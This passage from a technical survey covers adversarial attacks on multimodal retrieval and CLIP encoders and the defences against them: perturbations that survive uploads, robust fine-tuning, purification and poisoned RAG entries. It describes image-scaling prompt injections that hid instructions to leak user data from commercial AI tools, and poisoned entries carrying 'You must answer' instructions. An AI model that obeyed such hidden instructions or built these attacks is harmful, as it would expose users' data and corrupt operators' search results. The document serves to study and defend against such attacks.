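Further processing by the operator can remove perturbations that survived upload to the platform. On ResNet-50, 88.5% of the PGD images prepared for Facebook still worked after upload. When Liu and colleagues compressed the downloaded copies again at quality 75, only 39.5% still worked. However, the attackers hadn't prepared for this second compression.

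These attacks were untargeted, so the rates may overstate how well a seller's image would survive. They may also understate it, because most retrieval attacks allow several times as much change to the image as these did.

### Face photographs in a search engine

*Three-in-One* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests a retrieval attack through real uploads. The attack is meant to protect privacy by perturbing people's photographs so that someone who finds one on a social network can't use it to search for more pictures of that person. The perturbation is untargeted and universal, with a budget of 16/255.

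To prepare a perturbation for upload, Lv and colleagues alternate between two steps. They train a network to process images in a way that removes the current perturbation, then adjust the perturbation to survive that network. The network combines learned processing with simulated JPEG compression and handles the image both in pieces and as a whole. The researchers do not collect training pairs from the platforms because repeated uploads and downloads take time and may look suspicious.

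They tested it on a face search with 64-bit hash codes and a gallery of 12,370 photographs of 28 people. The table gives mean average precision with white-box access, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. They uploaded 84 altered images per method to each platform by hand.

| Perturbation | Before upload | After Facebook | After WeChat | After Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 83.0% | 79.8% | 83.3% |
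| DHTA, adapted to one perturbation for all images | 53.9% | 80.9% | 76.6% | 69.8% |
| *Once and for All* | 7.6% | 16.4% | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| *Three-in-One* | 4.6% | 9.9% | 14.0% | 5.3% |

The figures before upload come from a larger set of 1,400 queries, so small differences between the columns may be chance. Even so, Facebook and WeChat removed nearly all of the adapted DHTA's effect, while the two stronger perturbations remained effective on all three platforms. *Once and for All* did well without simulating any platform, perhaps because its large budget and use of one pattern for every image favour patterns that survive processing.

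The new perturbation also worked when the attacker had no access to the target model. A perturbation computed on VGG-16 cut precision on ResNet-50 from 83.2% to 26.7% after the images passed through Facebook. Lv and colleagues also show examples of images that passed through Facebook and then failed to find the person on Google Images and the Chinese service 360 Images, but they give no success rate for these services.

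This is good evidence that a perturbation can survive a real upload and still disrupt a search. It doesn't show that a seller could push a stored image into the results for a chosen query, because any wrong result counted as a success.

### Hubs after common transformations

The hub study's test is closer to a seller's situation, though the processing was simulated. Zhang and colleagues applied JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes, flips and geometric distortions to MS COCO images. Even without an attack, these transformations lowered R@1 for the correct images by an average of 14.1% across the encoders.

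Zhang and colleagues then included the same transformations when they optimised the hubs. On ImageBind, the adapted hubs ranked first for 24.6% of captions, compared with 85.1% for ordinary hubs without any transformations. The lower figure is still about 6,150 captions, around 60 times as many as for the strongest natural hub.

The 24.6% may be too low for ordinary uploads. A shopping site has no reason to mirror or skew a seller's photograph, and a hub prepared only for resizing and compression has fewer transformations to survive. But the figure could also be too high, because this attacker knew which transformations to expect.

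### Attacks without a real upload test

Researchers got the main results for hubs, poisoned image-text pairs and altered document pages by putting items directly into test collections. The hub study's Pinecone application and the attack on Amazon's Titan encoder did involve a working system's processing, but neither shows what happens after a social network or marketplace recompresses an image. Among the recommender studies, Liu and Larson worked offline, and Wang and colleagues only simulated a platform's processing.

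Researchers developing earlier retrieval attacks mostly paid little attention to whether perturbations survive compression, resizing and upload. Lv and colleagues reviewed 14 of these attacks, including HAG and DHTA, and rated three as having low robustness and the other eleven as having none. Li and colleagues' universal perturbation is one of the eleven, although they tested it on Google Images in 2018, so the rating doesn't mean that an attack was never tested on a real service.

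Attacks that change what a picture shows should survive processing much better than perturbations do. A handbag recoloured green stays green after JPEG compression, and large words on a product photograph usually remain readable. An attacker who can't learn how a platform processes images may therefore prefer a visible edit to a perturbation.

### Images that change when they shrink

An *image-scaling attack* exploits the resizing step. The full-size picture looks harmless, but different content appears when software shrinks it. A shopper might see a phone advertisement while the encoder receives a picture of a red bicycle. Even a perturbation-resistant encoder would represent the advertisement as a bicycle, because that is the image it receives.

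The simplest version of the attack works when software discards pixels instead of averaging them. Suppose it shrinks an image from 1,792 to 224 pixels on each side by keeping one pixel from every 8-by-8 square. The attacker can store the hidden picture in those pixels, changing 1.6% of the image. If the software averages each square instead, each pixel contributes 1/64 of the result, so changing one by the full 255 levels shifts the average by about 4.

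Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports that such attacks worked on commercial systems, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant. The security company used instructions that appeared in the shrunken images to extract a user's data. SecurityWeek notes that some of these products never show the user the shrunken image. A Black Hat Europe talk of the same title (2025) describes using test patterns to identify how a system resizes images, so an outside attacker doesn't need to know the method in advance.

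*Chameleon* (2025) describes an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image based on the model's responses. The paper reports a success rate of 84.5% across several scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that doesn't depend on discarded pixels. It uses an image generator to hide large letters in busy textures such as leaves or woven cloth. The texture distracts from the letters at full size, but shrinking the image blurs the texture and leaves the letters readable. An attack counts as successful if a model reports the hidden text after the image is shrunk but not at 512 by 512 pixels.

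With 300 images and four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the average success rate depended heavily on the final size:

| Size after shrinking | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

The low rate at 224 pixels may not hold for larger images resized for CLIP-type encoders. The test images started at 512 pixels, so reaching 224 shrank them by a factor of only 2.3. A photograph of 1,792 pixels would shrink by a factor of eight, the same as from 512 to 64. Zhao and colleagues didn't test larger originals, which might hide text that becomes readable at 224.

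JPEG compression did not weaken the attack in a separate test on 100 of their images. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 69% after compression at quality 75 followed by averaging, and 67% with averaging alone. The letters are large patterns, which both compression and averaging preserve.

Comparing the image at several sizes worked better. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, checks each image for text at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejects it if text consistently appears only in the smaller ones. It lowered the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after the attackers had adapted to it. It rejected none of the 110 harmless images in the two tests, but 110 images are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which would mean rejecting many harmless images on a large site.

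These studies tested models that read hidden instructions, not retrievers. A retrieval operator could show users the same shrunken copy that the encoder receives, at least during moderation, which is simpler than using ScaleGuard. CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data* lists a similar preview among Trail of Bits' recommendations, along with limiting upload size so the system doesn't have to shrink images. A preview would expose a hidden bicycle or hidden words, but not a small perturbation that survives resizing.

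## Image encoders trained to resist perturbation

Compression and resizing weaken perturbations only as a side effect, and an attacker can prepare for them. An operator can instead retrain the image encoder so that small pixel changes hardly move its embeddings. Researchers have retrained CLIP's image encoder this way, and the resulting encoders resist many perturbations of 2/255 to 4/255. But most attacks on retrieval allow larger perturbations, and the experiments described here don't include a hub or a poisoned image-text pair.

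### An attack inside the training

Training CLIP from scratch is expensive, so researchers start from its released weights and continue training on attacked images. This is *adversarial fine-tuning*, and it looks for encoder weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max loss( f(xᵢ + δᵢ) ) subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is an attack. For each training image, projected gradient descent searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the current encoder's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. The search starts again at every step because the old perturbation may not work on the new weights.

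In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained their image encoder for two passes over ImageNet, using ten attack steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

A ten-step search can miss the worst perturbation, so a robust encoder should be tested with stronger attacks. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested one encoder this way in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. Its accuracy under attack was 74.3% with both 50 and 1,000 steps, and a further 5,000 black-box queries revealed no more failures.

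### Two choices of loss

The main methods differ in what they count as damage. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), from 2023, uses class labels. It turns each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels into a text tₖ, such as "A photo of a dog", and trains the altered image to match the text for its own class y:

TeCoA loss = −log [ exp( cos( f(x + δ), h(t_y) ) ) / Σₖ exp( cos( f(x + δ), h(tₖ) ) ) ]

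FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original encoder and trains the new one to give the altered image the embedding that f₀ gives the clean image:

FARE loss = ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖²

TeCoA trains the encoder with only ImageNet's labels, so the training can distort how images relate to any other text. The training also doesn't constrain the embedding's length, which doesn't affect search by cosine similarity but does matter for generators such as LLaVA, which use the embedding without normalizing it.

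An operator can put a FARE encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. A perturbation of zero is within the budget, so a low FARE loss also means that unaltered images keep almost the same embeddings as before. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that for any text t, the change in cosine is limited:

| cos( f(x), h(t) ) − cos( f₀(x), h(t) ) | ≤ 2 ‖ f(x) − f₀(x) ‖ / ‖ f₀(x) ‖

If an image embedding of length 10 moves by 1, its cosine similarity with any text embedding changes by at most 0.2. That limit is large for a search where a correct photograph scores about 0.3, so an operator still has to measure the effect on rankings.

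An operator who switches to a robust image encoder can keep the text encoder and its stored embeddings, but must embed the gallery's images again. Until then, a poisoned image's old embedding remains close to the attacker's target.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the replacement in LLaVA, which uses CLIP to process images. The table gives LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks. The attacks were meant to make its output worse in general.

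| Image encoder | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE did better than TeCoA at both training budgets, with and without an attack. But even the most robust encoder lost more than half its score under attack at 4/255. It was harder to force LLaVA to produce a particular output, as someone attacking multimodal RAG might want to do. The encoders trained at 4/255 withstood all of those attacks.

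### Searching with an altered photograph

Croce and colleagues tested robust encoders on image-to-image retrieval, using OpenCLIP models fine-tuned to resist perturbations of up to 4/255. In each test, the attacker altered the query image and knew the encoder's weights but not the gallery.

The first test was to find other photographs of the same landmark in Oxford or Paris. Each city had 70 queries, with a gallery of about 5,000 images for Oxford and 6,300 for Paris. A perturbation of 4/255 that pushed the query's embedding away from the original cut the mean average precision of ordinary CLIP almost to zero. The FARE encoder did far better than CLIP under attack and only slightly worse on unaltered queries.

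The second test used retrieval to detect pornographic images. The system compared each query with 1,500 images labelled safe, unsafe or borderline, and gave it the label of the nearest one. The attacker collected 16 images of the opposite class and moved the query towards all of them at once, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows how often each encoder gave the correct label.

| Encoder | Unsafe image, no attack | Unsafe image, attack | Safe image, no attack | Safe image, attack |
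|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% |

With convolutional networks, FARE recognised unaltered images about as well as the original encoder did. The attack used twice the budget FARE was trained with. On a vision transformer, TeCoA recognised only 32.2% of unaltered unsafe images, perhaps because ImageNet's labels have little to do with this task.

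TeCoA did better than FARE in a different test, predicting which of two images people would find more similar to a third. On unaltered images, TeCoA matched people's choices 92.3% of the time, FARE 90.6% and the original encoder 87.2%. With perturbations of 4/255, the rates were 81.9% for TeCoA and 74.3% for FARE. An operator who chose an encoder from these results would pick TeCoA, even though FARE is better at retrieval.

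### Small edits to the query text

FARE leaves CLIP's text encoder as vulnerable as before. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, apply the same idea to text with a method called LEAF. For a text t and an edited version t′, the loss is

LEAF loss = ‖ h(t′) − h₀(t) ‖²

where h₀ is the original text encoder. Training looks for the worst t′ within one character edit of t. Gradients are of limited use for choosing characters, so LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions, picks the position that does the most damage, and then tries 50 random characters there. It rejects edits that create a new English word, since a search for "car" should not return the same results as one for "cat". When the researchers dropped this rule, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 65.5%, compared with 74.7% before the text training.

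The text-to-image search test used 1,000 MS COCO queries. The attacker changed one or two characters in each query to bring it closer to an unrelated text. The robust models combined a LEAF text encoder with a FARE image encoder trained at 2/255. The table gives R@1 for the correct image.

| Model | Encoders | No edit | One character | Two characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original | 49.1% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
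| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Robust | 48.7% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Original | 58.6% | 47.8% | 39.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Robust | 56.8% | 53.0% | 49.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Original | 60.6% | 47.9% | 37.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Robust | 56.0% | 52.3% | 48.7% |

With two edits, the robust models found the correct image about 10 percentage points more often. This could help users who make typing errors, and it may weaken attacks that put look-alike letters into stored captions.

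It doesn't directly help against a seller who uploads an altered picture. This test used unaltered images, so the results also don't show how the robust image encoder would rank such a picture. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that they did not test RAG or attacks that alter image and text together.

### Training with captions and descriptions

Search queries are usually more like captions than like class labels. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) found that perturbations designed to break an image's match with its label do much less damage to its match with a caption. Unaltered ImageNet photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 with their labels and 0.313 with their captions. TeCoA's perturbations reduced these averages to 0.120 for labels and 0.203 for captions.

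Waseda and colleagues' method, QT-AFT, adds captions written by a multimodal language model to FARE's objective. Its perturbations cut the image's cosine similarity with the caption to 0.091, so the encoder trains on attacks that do more damage to the content a caption describes. They report better average robustness at 4/255 than earlier methods across 16 classification datasets. The approach is promising for search, but classification results can't show how much it would help there.

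*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses descriptions of each class, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". Its method, SAFT, keeps the five descriptions closest to the label and computes perturbations against all five at once.

SAFT was also tested on retrieval, with attacks at 1/255. On MS COCO, its recall was 35.4% when searching for images and 43.3% when searching for captions. TGA-ZSR, an earlier method that SAFT builds on, reached 34.3% and 41.6%. SAFT's advantage was slightly larger on Flickr30K, at about 2.7 points in both directions. Without figures for unattacked searches, it is hard to tell how much the attack reduced each model's recall.

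All these methods adapt defences designed for general use or for classification. None of them trains the encoder against a stored item made to rank for queries meant for other items, which is the threat from a dishonest seller.

### The cost to ordinary searches

When there is no attack, training for robustness at 2/255 lowers R@1 on MS COCO by 0.4 points for the smallest of the three models, 1.8 for the next and 4.7 for the largest. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a smaller batch size in training may explain the largest model's lower accuracy on ImageNet, so its drop in R@1 may also be avoidable.

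Training an encoder with a larger perturbation budget lowers its performance on unattacked images more. In LLaVA, the score without an attack was 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE trained at a budget of 2/255, and 65.0 at 4/255.

The loss also depends on what people search for. In Waseda and colleagues' comparison, TeCoA, which had been trained on ImageNet's labels, recognised 63.3% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and FARE recognised 50.6%. On photographs of car models, which TeCoA hadn't been trained on, it recognised 12.6% and FARE 39.5%.

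*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports large drops in accuracy for encoders fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a small set of everyday categories. Ordinary CLIP recognised 65.4% of flower species, while one of the fine-tuned encoders recognised 27.8%. Under attack at 4/255, none of the fine-tuned encoders recognised more than 5% of the flowers or 1% of the car models. This matters to a shop because its customers want a particular model of car or handbag.

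An operator may be able to avoid some of the drawbacks of a robust encoder by using it as a second check. Croce and colleagues combined their FARE detector with an existing detector of unsafe images and rejected an image if either flagged it. The existing detector caught 28.2% of altered unsafe images by itself, and the combination caught at least 91.0%, but the share of unaltered safe images that passed fell from 98.2% to 89.6%. A search engine could require an item to score well on both its usual encoder and a robust one before ranking it highly, though Croce and colleagues did not test this.

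### Defences at 4/255 and attacks at 16/255

Robust encoders and attacks on retrieval mostly use different perturbation budgets:

| Use | Budget |
|---|---|
| SAFT, training and retrieval test | 1/255 |
| TeCoA and FARE, training | 2/255 or 4/255 |
| Landmark search, attack on robust encoder | 4/255 |
| Detection of unsafe images, attack on robust encoder | 8/255 |
| Altered document pages in multimodal RAG | 8/255 |
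| Hubs and poisoned medical images | 16/255 |
| Clean-label poisoned pairs and promoted product photographs | 32/255 |

Training at 4/255 teaches the encoder to keep its embedding steady near natural photographs. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can change each pixel by four times as much. Beyond 4/255, the picture is outside the region that training covered, and the encoder may respond much more strongly to further changes. In Croce and colleagues' tests, accuracy eventually fell to zero as the perturbation grew.

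A robust encoder could still make attacks easier to see if it forced the attacker to use a larger budget. The noise may also start to resemble what the target text describes. Croce and colleagues altered a grey image, with a very large budget, to match a text. The result looked like noise on ordinary CLIP but showed recognisable features of what the text described on the robust encoders. A seller who wanted a phone advertisement to match "red bicycle" on such an encoder might have to add recognisable parts of a bicycle to the image.

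Training at 16/255 would eliminate the gap in perturbation budgets but would probably reduce ordinary accuracy much more. Changes of that size can hide or create faint details, such as the texture of a fabric, so the encoder would have to ignore differences that shoppers care about.

### Why robust classification doesn't guarantee robust retrieval

Most tests of robust encoders ask whether an altered image keeps its correct label. A seller doesn't need to change the label. The uploaded image only has to score higher than its competitors for some query, as in this invented example:

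| Text | Advertisement, unaltered | Advertisement, altered | Best other image in the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Phone" | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| "Red bicycle" | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The encoder counts as robust because a classifier still labels the altered advertisement a phone. But the advertisement ranks first for the query "red bicycle" because the gallery has no good photograph of a red bicycle. If the gallery had one that scored 0.31, the advertisement would rank second, which may be enough for the seller.

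Conversely, a poor score in classification doesn't prove that an encoder is easy to exploit in a search. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the phone is labelled a "remote control", even if the image then matches neither text well, which wouldn't help the seller.

Robust accuracy is an average over images, but an attacker can choose which image to upload. Against the FARE encoder, 18.6% of altered unsafe images passed as safe. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who tried ten images would have an 87% chance of at least one passing. An attacker with the encoder's weights could test all ten privately and upload only the best.

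Retrieval tests can also fail to cover the threat. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) attacks ordinary CLIP by altering every image in the gallery and leaving the queries unchanged. This makes all the correct images harder to retrieve, whereas a seller leaves them intact and adds one competing image.

### Would a robust encoder stop a hub?

A FARE encoder leaves the text embeddings unchanged and the embeddings of clean images almost unchanged. The centre of the caption embeddings therefore stays where it was, with few genuine images near it, so the defence can work only by keeping the attacker's image from reaching it.

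In ImageBind, a random image's embedding is about 88 degrees from the captions' average direction. The hub at 16/255 was about 30 degrees from it, so the attack turned the embedding by at least 58 degrees. A turn of about 41 degrees would be enough to make an image as similar to the average caption as a correct photograph is to its own caption. If a robust encoder with similar geometry limited the turn to well under 41 degrees for every image at 16/255, universal hubs would rarely rank first.

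FARE penalises a large movement in any direction, including towards this centre. TeCoA may penalise movement towards the centre much less, because this raises the image's cosine with every label by a similar amount, and an equal increase in all the cosines does not change TeCoA's loss. The movement may also shrink the differences between the cosines, which does affect the loss, but the image can keep its correct label while it becomes a hub.

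The closest evidence is Croce and colleagues' attack on the detection of unsafe images, because moving a query towards 16 images is similar to aiming a hub at an average. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the altered image's nearest neighbour belonged to the attacker's class about 89% of the time on the ordinary encoder. On the FARE encoder, this happened for 18.6% of unsafe images and 34.2% of safe ones. A hub for text searches should be harder to produce because it would have to cross the modality gap, but once across, it would only have to outrank images that match the query less closely than in an image search.

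Researchers could settle the question by computing hubs at 16/255 on a robust encoder's own weights and counting the queries for which they rank first. Testing hubs made on ordinary CLIP would measure only how well the attack transfers, and could make the robust encoder look safer than it is.

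## Cleaning images and filtering retrieved entries

An operator who keeps an ordinary encoder can try to remove perturbations from images before embedding them, which is called *purification*. The operator can also filter suspicious entries out of the results before they reach the generator. Purification works fairly well on poisoned pairs that depend on a perturbation, at least if the attacker hasn't prepared for it, but it does almost nothing against false text paired with a genuine photograph.

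### Adding noise and removing it again

The best-known purification method is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It uses a diffusion model and starts by adding random noise to the image x:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

The number a is between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. Because it has learned what ordinary photographs look like, it replaces the lost detail with plausible detail, and most of the attacker's pattern should disappear.

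*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much removes what the picture shows. A shop's images could lose a logo or the texture of a fabric if too much noise is added.

Suppose an attacker changes every pixel value by 8 levels and the operator adds noise with a typical size of 50 levels. The noise hides the change at any one pixel. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's changes have a combined length of 8 × √150,528, or about 3,100 levels, while the noise typically moves the image by only 50 levels along that same direction. The noise therefore hides the pattern from a denoiser trained on natural photographs without destroying it, and an attacker who knows the denoiser may find a pattern that survives.

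*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that purifiers rarely bring back the original image. They mostly weaken a perturbation by smoothing it.

### Attacking through the purifier

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier protected by DiffPure recognised 71.2% of unaltered ImageNet photographs and 44.4% of photographs altered at 4/255. Ordinary CLIP recognised none of the altered photographs.

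The second figure depends on how well the attacker can compute a gradient through the purifier. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three difficulties: the gradient can vanish or explode over the many denoising steps, storing those steps takes a lot of memory, and the noise is different on each run.

A common shortcut is *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier on the image but computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. The approximation works well for blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image only slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so it gives a poor gradient for them. A diffusion purifier that withstands BPDA may still be vulnerable to a better attack.

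This seems to have happened with DiffPure. Its developers reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a later evaluation using full gradients, averaged over the random noise, found an accuracy of about 46.84%. DiffPure still helps, but much less than first reported.

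*Keep It Real* (2025) tested purifiers that compress an image with a neural network and then reconstruct it. One of them, Hyperprior, did well when the attacker computed gradients through it, but its accuracy collapsed when the attacker used approximate gradients or a black-box attack. The models that reconstructed more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under these adaptive attacks.

Simpler cleaning methods worked poorly in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which attacked 60 pages of the kind an AI agent reads. When noise was added but not removed, accuracy was 39.6% if the attacker didn't know about the defence and 12.1% if the attacker did. With JPEG compression, the corresponding figures were 40.0% and 8.3%.

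None of these experiments tested an attack on search. A seller needs only one successful image, so an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes hours of computing per image.

### Cleaning the embedding instead

CLIPure leaves the pixels alone and changes the embedding that CLIP computes from them. It assumes that perturbed images get unusual embeddings, and it moves each embedding towards a more typical one before comparing it with any text. There are two versions:

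- CLIPure-Diff judges how typical an embedding is with a diffusion model from DALL·E 2 that was built to generate CLIP image embeddings.
- CLIPure-Cos uses the embedding t of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a." and repeats the following step ten times, where u is the image's embedding and η is the step size.

u ← u + η ∇ cos(u, t)

In the first results, CLIPure-Cos correctly classified 72.6% of altered ImageNet photographs at 4/255, far more than DiffPure, and took only 14% longer than ordinary CLIP.

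In an appendix, Zhang, Bi and colleagues explain that these figures are wrong. Their test code hadn't passed gradients through the cleaning steps, so the attacks were much weaker than intended. They then ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CLIPure-Cos's accuracy fell to 3.32%, compared with 91.1% as first reported.

CLIPure-Diff's accuracy against Square Attack averaged 59.9% over 13 datasets, but BPDA reduced that average to 0.1%. The paper's main tables still contain the old figures, and another table lists CLIPure-Diff at 94.6% under a version of BPDA.

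The new test's comparison with robust encoders is also doubtful. TeCoA and FARE had identical accuracy on each dataset's unaltered images, and almost the same accuracy as ordinary CLIP. In the earlier test, they averaged 54.2% and 61.1%, well below CLIP's 73.1%. The new test may have used CLIP's original weights for all three by mistake.

The appendix also explains why CLIPure-Cos did so little harm to clean images. The gradient of a cosine with respect to a vector is perpendicular to that vector. The step size of 30 is so large that one step carries the embedding past the phrase and the next carries it back. After ten steps, the embedding is close to where it started, so the method hardly cleans anything.

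A working version could still cause problems in text-to-image search. In Zhang, Bi and colleagues' plot, the unfinished phrase is in the middle of the class texts. A hub is aimed at a similar place, so CLIPure-Cos would probably rate it as unusually typical. Moving every other image towards the same point would also make the gallery's images harder to tell apart. The published tests cover only classification.

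### The cost of cleaning 500,000 images

Zhang, Bi and colleagues measured running times on one RTX 4090 graphics card with CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. Liu and colleagues, who developed Poisoned-MRAG, took about 23 hours on four A100 processors to run a different diffusion purifier on OVEN's 335,135 images. The last column shows the time per image multiplied by 500,000.

| Method | Processor | Time per image | 500,000 images on one processor |
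|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | RTX 4090 | 2.22 seconds | 12.8 days |
| CLIPure-Diff | RTX 4090 | 0.01 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| CLIPure-Cos | RTX 4090 | 0.00041 seconds | 3.4 minutes |
| Purifier used on OVEN | A100 | 0.99 seconds | 5.7 days |

The OVEN figure is the best guide for a real gallery because it comes from a real knowledge base. Four A100s would clean 500,000 images in about 34 hours. At $2 per A100-hour, this would cost about $275. Cleaning each new upload after that would take about a second.

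Liu and colleagues consider purification less practical for large systems because of its running time. This is a fair concern for a gallery of 100 million images, which would take about 27,000 processor-hours to purify. For a gallery of 500,000, the loss of accuracy in ordinary searches is probably a bigger problem than the running time. On OVEN, purification lowered the share of correct answers from 82% to 70% even without an attack.

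An operator who also wanted to clean users' photographs would have to do it during each search, adding a second or two to the wait.

### Four defences against poisoned pairs

Liu and colleagues tested purification and three other defences against their own attacks:

- Paraphrasing: GPT-4 rewords the user's question before the search, in case the attacker's text is tied to the exact wording.
- Duplicate removal: the operator deletes entries whose image files are identical.
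- Changed retrieval: the system searches with only the photograph or only the question, or runs both searches separately and merges the results.

The table gives ASR-G for each defence. The tests of changed retrieval used 20 questions and the others used 50.

| Defence | Knowledge base | Clean-label, before | Clean-label, after | Dirty-label, before | Dirty-label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
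| Paraphrasing | InfoSeek | 94% | 74% | 98% | 95% |
| Paraphrasing | OVEN | 88% | 87% | 96% | 95% |
| Duplicate removal | InfoSeek | 94% | 94% | 98% | 54% |
| Duplicate removal | OVEN | 88% | 88% | 96% | 78% |
| Purification | OVEN | 88% | 22% | 96% | 92% |
| Photograph only | InfoSeek | 95% | 60% | 100% | 85% |
| Question only | InfoSeek | 95% | 75% | 100% | 40% |
| Separate searches, merged | InfoSeek | 95% | 65% | 100% | 85% |

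Purification helps against clean-label pairs because their images need a perturbation to match the user's photograph. It lowered their ASR-R on OVEN from 95% to 30%. When Liu and colleagues left out the perturbation, ASR-R was 31% and ASR-G was 22%. Purification therefore removed almost all of the perturbation's effect, and the remaining successes came from the text and the picture itself.

A dirty-label pair contains the user's own photograph, so purification has no perturbation to remove. The pair's ASR-R fell from 100% to about 73% after purification, perhaps because the purified copy no longer matched the photograph exactly, but the generator still usually gave the attacker's answer.

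Duplicate removal, by contrast, deletes most dirty-label pairs but no clean-label pairs, because each clean-label pair has its own image. The attacker injects five dirty-label pairs per question, all with the same photograph, and the operator deletes all but one. Using both defences would still leave that one pair per question, which was enough for an ASR-G of 78% on OVEN.

Duplicate removal is also easy to evade. The operator compares SHA-256 hashes, which change completely if a single pixel value changes by one level. An attacker could change one pixel in each copy and keep all five pairs. Comparing embeddings or perceptual hashes, which stay similar after small changes, would catch these near-copies. But many honest sellers use the same manufacturer's photograph, so the operator would also delete genuine listings.

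Paraphrasing the question didn't help much, because the photograph still matches however the user words it. *Hidden in the Metadata* found paraphrasing similarly weak against false captions.

Changing how the system retrieves entries reduced accuracy without an attack more than any other defence. The normal system answered 95% of these questions correctly when it wasn't attacked. Searching by photograph alone lowered that to 35%, and searching by question alone lowered it to 15%. The low accuracy of searching by question alone is unsurprising, since a question like "Which building is this?" doesn't name the building. Merging the two searches gave 60% accuracy without an attack, but the attacks still succeeded for 65% to 85% of questions.

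The results in the table are for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, because Liu and colleagues did not let the attacker adapt to any of these defences. An attacker who knew about them could include the purifier in the optimisation, or average the objective over several wordings of the question. Against a photograph-only search, the attacker could optimise the image to match the photograph alone instead of the whole query.

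### Training a few prompts instead of the whole encoder

In *DSPrompt*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) try to make the retriever itself less sensitive to poisoned entries. They train it on attacks, as with the robust encoders in the previous section, but leave all of its original weights unchanged. Instead, they add a few *soft prompts*, learned vectors that the encoder processes together with the image patches or text tokens.

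Each early layer gets one prompt vector, each middle layer gets two, and each late layer gets four. The encoder discards each layer's prompts before the next layer, so only their influence on the other vectors remains. The prompts add less than 1% to the number of parameters.

For each training query, the method goes through these steps:

1. An automated attacker picks the false text that the current retriever ranks highest. Some of the candidates include the user's question and an instruction such as "You must answer…".
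2. The attacker perturbs an unrelated image for 20 steps, with a budget of about 13/255, to bring the whole pair closer to the query.
3. The training adjusts the prompts so that the genuine entry scores higher than the poisoned ones.

The main part of the loss is

−log [ exp( s(q, d)/τ ) / ( exp( s(q, d)/τ ) + Σⱼ exp( s(q, nⱼ)/τ ) ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity, q the query, d the genuine entry and τ a temperature. The nⱼ are the poisoned entries and the genuine entries for other queries. A second term does the same with queries and entries swapped, to discourage hubs. A third penalises any change in the embeddings of genuine queries and entries.

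The attacker makes new poisoned entries at every step, so the prompts can't adapt to a fixed set. Training used 5,000 queries that did not appear in the tests.

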